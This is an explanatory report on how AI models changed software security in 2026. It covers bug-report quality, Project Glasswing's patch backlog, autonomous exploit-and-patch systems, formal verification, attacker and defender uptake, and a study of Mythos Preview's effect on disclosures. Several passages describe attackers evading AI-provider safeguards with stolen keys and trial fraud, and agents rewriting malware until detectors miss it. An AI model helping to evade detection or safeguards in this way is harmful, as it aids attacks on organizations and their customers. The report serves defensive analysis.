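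Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the change came in March, and that 15 to 16 percent of reports now describe a confirmed vulnerability, the same share as before AI or slightly more. A larger share than before also identify ordinary bugs. By then curl had ended its rewards, and the models had improved. The models probably matter more, since people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same thing. They were responding to an informal poll on social media, which can't show how common the change is.

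More accurate reports did not reduce the curl team's work. Suppose curl received 100 reports in part of 2025, of which five were valid. If the volume doubled and 15.5 percent were valid, it would receive 200 reports in the same period of 2026, of which 31 would be valid. The team would have about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and 169 other reports to read, up from 95. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during the year and warned that some projects would struggle without more maintainers.

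### Thousands reported, hundreds patched

Project Glasswing provides the largest public count of what happens to flaws after AI finds them. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let about 50 organizations search their software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before similarly capable models became common. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the counts below come from those scans. greg k-h quoted the May figures from the dashboard at the time, and the later figures come from Anthropic (2026).

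| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch almost tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

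*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, states that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before publication, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

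The first reason was weaker by November, because the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported in May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported that month, more than half of those flaws would still have no known patch.

Some of the unpatched reports, though, don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 percent, but the confirmed findings include flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they consider them harmless in practice.

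Others have questioned the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. Patrick Garrity checked the published records about five months into the project and reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could repeat the count. Anthropic has since corrected some of its numbers, and in November it removed many duplicates from its total of reported flaws. The exact ratio of patched to reported flaws is therefore uncertain, but none of the corrections comes close to closing the gap.

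Maintainers also can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to fix the worst flaws first, because it rated nearly every flaw high or critical. Among the flaws in the ledger with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

### Where each step stalls

Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw. By November, the security firms had reviewed about a sixth of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Claude models had found. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of the whole program, and that many confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity. Other people find some of these flaws in the meantime, and Garrity counted 18 cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The wait did no harm in those cases, but an attacker could have found the flaw first.

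Repair stalls because open-source maintainers are few and often unpaid. As Stenberg points out, an open-source project typically offers no guarantees, so no law obliges it to fix anything. By contrast, businesses used Anthropic's Claude Security scanner to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic began offering it to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these customers fixing their own code, without having to persuade a stranger to do it.

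Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser shows that open-source projects can keep up if they have paid staff. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla later found 271 more vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview and fixed them for a single version of the browser. These fixes benefit everyone who uses Firefox, but few projects have as much money as Mozilla.

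After a project writes a patch, it has to release it, usually on a schedule and together with other patches. Companies that build the code into their own products then test the new version and issue their own updates. The growing number of flaws being found is making these updates bigger. By May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own monthly totals to keep growing. Each additional patch could break something, which gives a hospital or a bank a reason to test an update for longer before installing it.

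Installation is the last step and the hardest to observe. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but notes that a release does not guarantee that many people have installed it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and set up a perfect copy of a bank's site. wolfSSL has fixed the flaw, but the patch gap for a device that contains the library lasts at least until the manufacturer passes on the fix. In the meantime, attackers can use the published fix to build an exploit.

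Reporting a flaw privately to a maintainer doesn't make it more dangerous unless the report leaks. But the risk grows with every week the flaw goes unfixed, because people with similar tools often find the same flaws. In April, Stenberg said it was a good time for criminals, who could find the same problems before projects had the time and people to fix them.

### Can AI clear the backlog it creates?

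AI models that can find flaws might also be able to write the patches, and OpenAI has tried this on the Linux kernel. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a system that runs without human direction. Two groups of AI agents, called scouts and analysts, search the code. Further stages confirm each flaw, work out whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. The flaws were of a type called local privilege escalation, which lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer take complete control of it.

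One run of OpenAI's cyber model produced patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws and cost $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw, including a working exploit for each. The system had identified 1,724 flaws in total, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing about a third of the 948 in public.

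A company can therefore find and draft repairs for more serious kernel flaws than most teams would see in years, for the price of a few engineers' salaries. A maintainer who receives a patch with a report only has to review it, which is usually quicker than writing one. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers move quickly, but in the spring the kernel's security list was already getting five to ten reports a day. At that rate, 948 more would be another three to six months' worth. Reviewers also can't assume the patches work, because repairs in Heldt and colleagues' tests often stopped one exploit and let another through.

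The same run produced an exploit for every flaw. OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders could not repeat the work with it. If they could, the exploits would be ready as soon as the system finished, while each patch would still need to be reviewed, released and installed. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) expect attackers to gain in the short term because attack and defense differ so much in cost. They think the same technology may make good defensive practice available to many more people in the long run.

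AI-written patches help most when an organization controls every step from writing a fix to installing it. A company that finds a flaw in its own web service can have a model write the fix, test it and install it the same afternoon, and its customers don't have to do anything. For shared code that runs on other people's machines, the model makes writing the fix faster, but that was only one of several causes of delay.

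### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Formal verification goes further than repairing flaws one at a time, by proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never writing outside its own memory. A small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms every step, so a proof that passes can be trusted even if an unreliable AI model wrote it. This gives defenders the automatic test that Montenegro thought they lacked, and it takes little effort to run. The method is decades old but was too laborious for nearly all software. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

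In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned existing tests into proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs by running them on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Random testing can miss an input that causes a crash. Claude instead proved that no input up to a certain size could cause one, in some cases after patching bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

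Their scope is narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- The proofs cover 239 test entry points, which are particular ways of calling a library. A program that calls it in another way gets no guarantee.
- They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They show that the test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that its answers are right.
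- They assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than those in most servers, laptops and phones.

The third condition excludes many serious flaws. For example, the curl flaw that jjchuck reported let an attacker get past an authentication check by replaying old data. The attack did not need to crash the program, so a proof of this kind would not have ruled out the flaw.

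Two other projects have since relaxed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most servers and many laptops. The proof covers only that program, but the security firm Zellic plans to reuse the method for others.

In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and proved important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. The proofs cover the form of the code that runs on ARM processors, the kind in most phones, and the agents didn't change Signal's code to make the proofs easier.

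The Signal proof also shows where people are still needed. The checker can confirm its roughly 6.5 million lines without help, but the proof rests on about 26,000 lines that state what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. A mistake there could make a valid proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells that expertise. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

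A patch removes one flaw, while a proof shows that no flaws of a certain kind remain in the part of the program it covers, so a stronger model won't help attackers find one there. The proof protects everyone who uses that code, and Anthropic paid for it, which eases the shortage of such work that economists would predict. If the code changes, it needs a new proof. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the library's users are protected only after the maintainers accept the patch and the new version reaches users' machines.

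## Who takes up new AI capabilities faster, attackers or defenders?

A model that anyone can use changes the balance between attackers and defenders only when people use it. A group's uptake is how quickly and fully it does so. A gap in uptake can determine who gains from a new tool, as in the example of the program with 100 flaws.

Uptake varies widely between countries, even among ordinary users. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An organization with access still has to choose a tool, get the money approved, connect the tool to its systems and act on what it finds. An employee who asks a chatbot about a suspicious email is using AI, but the company's servers may be as exposed as before.

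### Why attackers might move first

Criminals can try a new model the day it comes out, without waiting for purchasing approval. Companies are slower, partly because their mistakes do more harm. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools more easily than defenders can. A failed attack often has little consequence for the attacker, whereas a security system that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers can do serious damage. Attackers might even provoke such mistakes by feeding an automated defense misleading signals until it locks out the network's administrators.

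Attackers can also live with a very low success rate, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out. An attacker who is after money will try an attack when:

**chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt**

Suppose that breaking into a small firm would bring in $50,000, but an attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labor and works 5 percent of the time. The expected revenue is $2,500, which is less than the labor costs, so the attacker leaves the firm alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $100, the attack is profitable even if the agent is less skilled and succeeds only 1 percent of the time, because the expected revenue is then $500.

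*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, 2025) is about "trailing-edge organizations", which attackers would start to target if AI made attacks cheaper. These organizations run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Many have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, so managers saw little reason to spend more on security. AI could also weaken the threat of prosecution. Investigators often identify attackers by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, and an AI agent can write new tools and work around the clock.

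Even large companies can fall into this group. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The credit reporting agency Equifax circulated the warning and finished patching within days, but overlooked an old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and copied the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. AI can now help a company keep track of all its software, which might have revealed the old application. But auditors had advised Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory and automate its patching, and it had not followed the advice, even though ordinary software could have done much of the work.

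Among defensive uses of AI, Murphy and Stone expect tools for writing and reviewing code to spread faster than tools that watch networks for intruders. Most programmers use one of a few languages, so coding tools work in much the same way everywhere. Every company's network is different, so a monitoring tool has to be adapted to each one, and someone has to pay for that work and for running the model afterward.

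### The cost of checking everything

Defenders may also be unable to afford the best models everywhere they need them. A conventional security program costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but an AI model needs computing power for everything it reads and writes, and Withers notes that the leading models do better when they run for longer. A defender has to pay for this everywhere an intruder might get in, while an attacker can pay to target only a few of those places.

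Suppose that searching one system thoroughly for flaws costs $1,000 and a company has 2,000 systems. The company needs $2 million to search them all, but an attacker can search 20 of them for $20,000 and may need only one flaw. If the price falls by 90 percent, the company still has to spend a hundred times as much as the attacker. By then, a better and more expensive model may have come out. Withers estimates that the price of any given level of capability has fallen tenfold a year or more since 2020, while the price of the newest models has stayed in the tens of dollars per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

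Withers presents this as a possibility and thinks the case that AI helps defenders remains strong. For widely shared software, computing costs do not seem to be the main obstacle so far. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost very little per Linux user, and Anthropic's scans of open-source projects were limited by a shortage of reviewers, not computing power. The CNAS argument applies better to software an organization wrote for its own use, because nobody else has a reason to pay to search it.

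Attackers do not always pay for their computing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers also register accounts automatically to exploit free trials. Defenders have to pay full price, so theft and fraud widen the gap that Withers describes.

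### The case that defenders have more to gain

The security researcher Joshua Saxe draws the opposite conclusion in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, and that they have far more of the processors that run AI. He adds that defenders control the software and networks under attack, so they can have a model check for flaws before they release anything. He also thinks defenders have a stronger motive to use AI, because they are losing and badly need to improve. Skilled, well-funded attackers have less to gain, in his view, because they can already break into any organization they want.

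Saxe gives no figures, but defenders have the larger workforce and budget. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that organizations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. Microsoft (2026) reports in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that its security staff is equivalent to 35,000 full-time engineers. But these totals are a poor guide to how well any one victim is defended. Microsoft's engineers can protect people who use Microsoft's products, but they could not have found the application that Equifax forgot. An attacker can direct all their effort at whichever organization has the fewest defenders.

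Owning the code helps companies that write their own software. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be fixed before the faulty version was released. Mozilla also repaired flaws in Firefox quickly. A company that depends on an old program can't get such repairs if the supplier has closed. Murphy and Stone also point out that checking new code before release will improve security only gradually, because most of the code in use has already been released.

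Saxe's point about motive is less convincing. If elite hackers can already break in anywhere, the main danger from AI is that it lets less skilled people do some of the same things to many more victims. Being at risk also doesn't always make managers act. According to Murphy and Stone, companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack, and customers whose data leaks bear part of the loss. Saxe's own list of urgent repairs supports this, since it includes administrator pages open to the internet, accounts without a second login check and software with known flaws. Organizations could have fixed all of these years ago without AI.

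### What AI companies have seen attackers do

Saxe also argues from the record that attackers have not transformed their methods, even though AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years. Readers can check this claim against the regular reports on attackers published by the companies that run AI models and investigate break-ins.

The reports from 2025 mostly describe attackers using AI to speed up old methods. In September, Withers noted that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had seen state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China use chatbots for research, translation and coding, but had not seen a fundamentally new kind of attack. Google soon identified malware that queried a language model while running, though its Threat Intelligence Group called the technique nascent. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026)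 still found attackers pursuing the same goals faster, typically with a person in control.

The most detailed count of attackers' AI use is in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds (560) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which takes more skill. But attackers increasingly used AI for these later stages of an attack, and the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

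During 2026, the reports began to describe attacks in which AI did more of the work:

- In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI (in the strict sense of zero-day). It let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google inferred that AI had helped from the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. A criminal group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.
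- In September, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognized it.
- The same month, Google described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation. According to CyberInsider, this took less than six hours.
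- In November, Google reported attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved, for the first time. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system compared web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it.

Most of these attacks still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched software. Google's November report makes the same point and says the change was in speed and scale. Speed alone can matter a great deal, because a system that turns a patch into an attack without waiting for a person makes the patch gap more dangerous for everyone who updates slowly. As an example of scale, one French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that the developers had left inside.

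Attackers have also been quick to adopt tools made for defenders. ARTEX is a free program that uses AI agents for penetration testing, which is an authorized attack on an organization's network to find its weaknesses. The FBI warned in November that criminals had been using it since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Markovic reports that, for now, such tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to detect.

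Saxe, writing in July before the autumn reports, was largely right that attackers were improving on existing methods. The claim that they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where the developer can watch and block them, has proved less accurate. The Russian group used Claude at every stage of its operations, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Monitoring may still have some effect, since Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. But because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions, such safeguards can also block defenders.

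### What each company can and cannot see

All of these reports come from companies that see only part of what attackers do.

| Company | Main evidence | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude accounts that it caught and banned | Misuse it did not detect, and attackers using other models |
| Google | Use of Gemini, break-ins investigated by its Mandiant unit, its own research on attackers | Break-ins that victims never noticed or handled without Mandiant |
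| Microsoft | Signals from its own products and customers | Attacks on organizations that use other products |

None of the three can see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer until something goes wrong. Google learned of the fully automatic system because its operator had left a server exposed to the internet. More careful attackers may have similar systems that nobody has found.

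The samples can also exaggerate attackers' use of AI. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to study them, and it describes the cases in its September report as notable rather than typical. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the rise in risk ratings from 33 to 56 percent could partly reflect better detection of serious attackers. Google and Microsoft sell security services and may gain customers when attackers look formidable.

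The reports therefore show that certain uses of AI exist, but give little evidence of how common they are. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. He was making an informed assumption, and "using AI" could mean anything from translating an email to running a whole attack. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025, but the count does not show how many attackers had used AI.

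### How far defenders have got

Measuring uptake among defenders requires asking organizations that use no AI as well as those that do. Security companies mostly hear from their customers, who are already spending money on security. Microsoft, for example, reported that its Security Copilot assistant made security professionals faster and more accurate, but that is not evidence about firms without any security professionals.

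Early US government reports were discouraging. Withers quotes David McKeown, a senior security official at the Department of Defense, who had looked for uses of AI in cybersecurity and in March 2024 was "not seeing too many." That July, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the results of a trial that used AI to find vulnerabilities. In some cases, analysts needed considerable time to learn the tools and gained almost nothing from them. These judgments concern much weaker models than those of 2026, so they show that defenders were slow to start but provide little evidence about their current use of AI.

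Some defenders now move quickly, such as the businesses that patched their own code with Anthropic's scanner. But these businesses chose to use the tool, so they show what a willing organization can do but aren't evidence of how many others would do the same.

Many British businesses have yet to adopt protections that are older, cheaper and simpler than an AI security tool. In a 2025 government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year. These figures do not measure the use of AI, and businesses with an update policy may not follow it. A business that takes months to install updates will benefit little from a model that finds flaws quickly.

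A single answer about who is faster would be misleading because defenders differ so much. A software company with its own security team may well adopt AI sooner than most criminals. A small manufacturer with one overworked technician probably won't, and an attacker can choose to target the manufacturer. Microsoft, which can observe a great many organizations, thinks attackers are ahead for now. Coker's 2026 article for Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft*, reports that the company warned in October that AI had given attackers the advantage in speed and scale.

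### How the average can improve while most organizations lose

If uptake is this uneven, total losses from cyberattacks could fall even as most organizations become less safe. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, ten large ones use AI to strengthen their defenses, while 90 small ones do nothing and attract more attacks.

| | Yearly loss per organization, before | Yearly loss per organization, after | Total before | Total after |
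|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large companies | $10 million | $6 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| 90 small companies | $100,000 | $300,000 | $9 million | $27 million |
| All 100 | | | $109 million | $87 million |

Total losses fall by a fifth, but 90 of the 100 organizations lose three times as much as before. Whether AI has made the group safer depends on whether safety is measured by total losses or by the number of organizations that lose more. The large companies might be able to compensate the small ones and still be better off, but they are not obliged to.

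The harm also spreads beyond the organizations that failed to protect themselves. In one attack that Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Russian espionage group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, and used them to target people connected with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers. A ministry with excellent security on its own network can still be exposed when an official uses hotel WiFi.

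An attack can also be destructive without being very profitable. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. If attacks become cheaper, attackers could find it worthwhile to cause enormous damage for very small gains.

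Protection can also spread to customers when a large supplier uses AI to repair its software. But many of the least protected organizations are slow to install updates, so they gain most from suppliers that install the updates for them.

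## What happened when defenders got a strong model first?

For several months in 2026, Anthropic gave some of the world's largest software companies, and no one else, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The model was better at finding software flaws than any tool available to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) treats the launch as a natural experiment, an event that gives one group something and withholds it from another, roughly as a researcher would in a trial. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, counted the flaws each group disclosed, identified who had found them and checked which ones attackers later used.

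### Who got the model and who couldn't

Anthropic announced the project on April 7 with twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, which it did not name. All of them were to search their own software and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. IBM announced in May that it had joined. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

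The head start was likely to be short. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

Mythos Preview was well ahead of the alternatives. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of models' ability to write working exploits, according to figures that Mosk cites. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's best public model 38.1. GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4.

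Chinese firms had to rely on models like the last of these. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that Chinese entities own or control, wherever those companies operate. The rule predates Project Glasswing, so the software makers among them could not have joined.

### Comparing two changes

Disclosures were rising across much of the industry in 2026, so simply comparing counts from before and after the launch would overstate Mythos's effect. Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

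Suppose firms with a model go from disclosing 30 flaws a month to 90, while firms without it go from 10 to 15. Disclosures in the second group rose by half for other reasons, such as better public tools. If disclosures in the first group would also have risen by half without the model, they would have reached 45, so the model accounts for the doubling from 45 to 90. The groups can differ in size, but the calculation works only if their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the model.

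Mosk's treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison is with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and router makers such as Tenda, over the six months before and after the launch. A second comparison is with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not named partners, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. It ends in May because some of them may have joined in June.

Nobody can observe how the Glasswing firms would have grown without the model, but Mosk ran several checks. The Glasswing and Chinese firms showed no clear divergence before partners began using Mythos. Mosk also tested a false launch date one year earlier and found no effect. The estimated increase was still at least 100 percent no matter which one Glasswing firm was left out.

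Chinese law could also have skewed the results, because it requires vendors to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. If the authorities had begun withholding disclosures in April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. But Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46. Mosk acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

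### More flaws, including serious ones

Mosk measures proportional changes in log points. An increase of 0.784 log points means there were about 2.2 (e^0.784) times as many disclosures as there would otherwise have been.

| Flaws disclosed by the Glasswing firms | Compared with | Log points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Chinese firms, to September | 0.784 | 120% |
| All | 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May | 0.339 | 40% |
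| High impact | Chinese firms, to September | 0.919 | 150% |
| Usable remotely without an account | Chinese firms, to September | 0.747 | 110% |

The Glasswing firms had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the increase in the first row amounts to about 36 more per firm each month. With only 13 treated firms, the true figure could be quite different. A cautious test that treats each firm as a single observation gives a range of 40 to 240 percent for the increase.

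The raw average rose much further, from 29 to 116 disclosures a month, mainly because of Microsoft and Google. Google had averaged 70 a month since January 2024 and reached 671 a month between June and September, while the Linux Foundation's disclosures barely changed. The estimate of 120 percent gives every firm equal weight, so it better reflects a typical participant. When Mosk used a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

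High-impact flaws, those with more potential for damage than the median, rose to about two and a half times their expected number, or 23 more per firm each month. Mythos found both mistakes that make a program crash, which a computer can confirm automatically, and flaws such as a missing permission check, which can be recognized only by understanding what the program is supposed to do. The two kinds rose about equally.

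Companies might also have been publishing a backlog of old reports. Mosk checked this by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing the flaw. A backlog would have raised the median, but it fell from 75 to 22 days, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. These figures do not show how quickly companies fixed flaws, because a company may reserve a CVE number only once a fix is ready.

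The best evidence that the model itself helped is that firms' own staff found more flaws. A Glasswing firm's staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month before the launch and 32 a month afterward. Firms often don't say who found a flaw, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Outsiders also found more, 54 a month per firm, up from 18. Individuals with no stated employer accounted for 33 of the 54, up from 11. These individuals had no access to Mythos, yet they contributed about a quarter of the raw increase, almost as much as the firms' own teams. The records do not show how many of them used public AI models.

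### How much of the increase came from Mythos?

Chinese firms lacked access to Anthropic's public models as well as Mythos, so part of the 120 percent may come from models that other firms could buy. Anthropic released one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5. Poleg tracks twenty large companies in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* and notes that the rise in serious flaws was already under way that month.

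Mosk tested this by allowing the Glasswing firms a separate jump from February onward. The increase from April then shrinks to about 63 percent, on top of an earlier jump of about 57 percent. The test does not cleanly separate the effects of the two models, because many partners were already using Mythos in March and the earlier jump includes some of its effect. In the version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, most of the increase is still attributed to Mythos. But a sizable part of the gap with Chinese firms may reflect tools that were on general sale.

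The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a useful check because they could use the same public models, and the estimate against them is only 40 percent. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Even against the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms were only 0.24 log points above their February level in April and 0.52 in May. The biggest increases came from June onward, just after the comparison with the 26 firms ends.

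Mosk also assumes that none of the 26 had Mythos before June, but some did. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, had found 2,000 bugs while using Mythos. Morgan Stanley's chief executive told analysts in April that the bank had access, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) adds Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America, citing people familiar with the matter. All five companies belong to Mosk's comparison group.

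If a comparison firm used Mythos to publish more flaws, the model's effect would look smaller than it was. The four banks and Cloudflare probably made little difference, because the banks had no published flaws in Mosk's data and Cloudflare published none in April or May. But more than 40 early participants remain unnamed, and others among the 26 comparison firms could have been using the model.

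Cloudflare also shows what disclosure counts leave out. It rated 400 of its 2,000 bugs as high or critical, and none of them appears in the April and May figures. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix a flaw without announcing it, because customers have nothing to install. Mosk's method could miss nearly all of the benefit for companies like this.

Greater attention to finding bugs may also have mattered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations, some inside Project Glasswing and some outside it. They disclosed more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before the announcement, and Epoch AI thinks part of the spike may come from increased interest in looking for bugs. A company that has publicly joined a project to secure the world's software, with free use of the model, is likely to assign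 more people to the work. Mosk's estimates therefore measure the effect of joining Project Glasswing, which gave members more than the model.

### Repairs kept pace, among the flaws that came out

Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms became slower to fix flaws, even though open-source maintainers were struggling with their backlogs during the same months. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from outside researchers and reports them to vendors, records when it sent each report and when the vendor shipped a fix. In 658 such cases, Glasswing firms took no longer to ship fixes than before, relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The organizations that package Linux for users also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

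These records include a flaw only after the vendor has fixed and disclosed it. If a firm repairs the easy half of its flaws in a week and leaves the rest in a queue, its average repair time looks short. Large queues are plausible, since Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month.

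The gap has since widened. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The 13 firms in Mosk's study published about 9,000 between April and September, regardless of who found them. The difference could include a very large backlog, but it doesn't measure one, because the larger number covers many more organizations and probably includes flaws in private systems that never get a CVE number. Mosk suggests that the firms' capacity to fix flaws may be limiting disclosure, in which case Mythos helped them find more than the estimates show.

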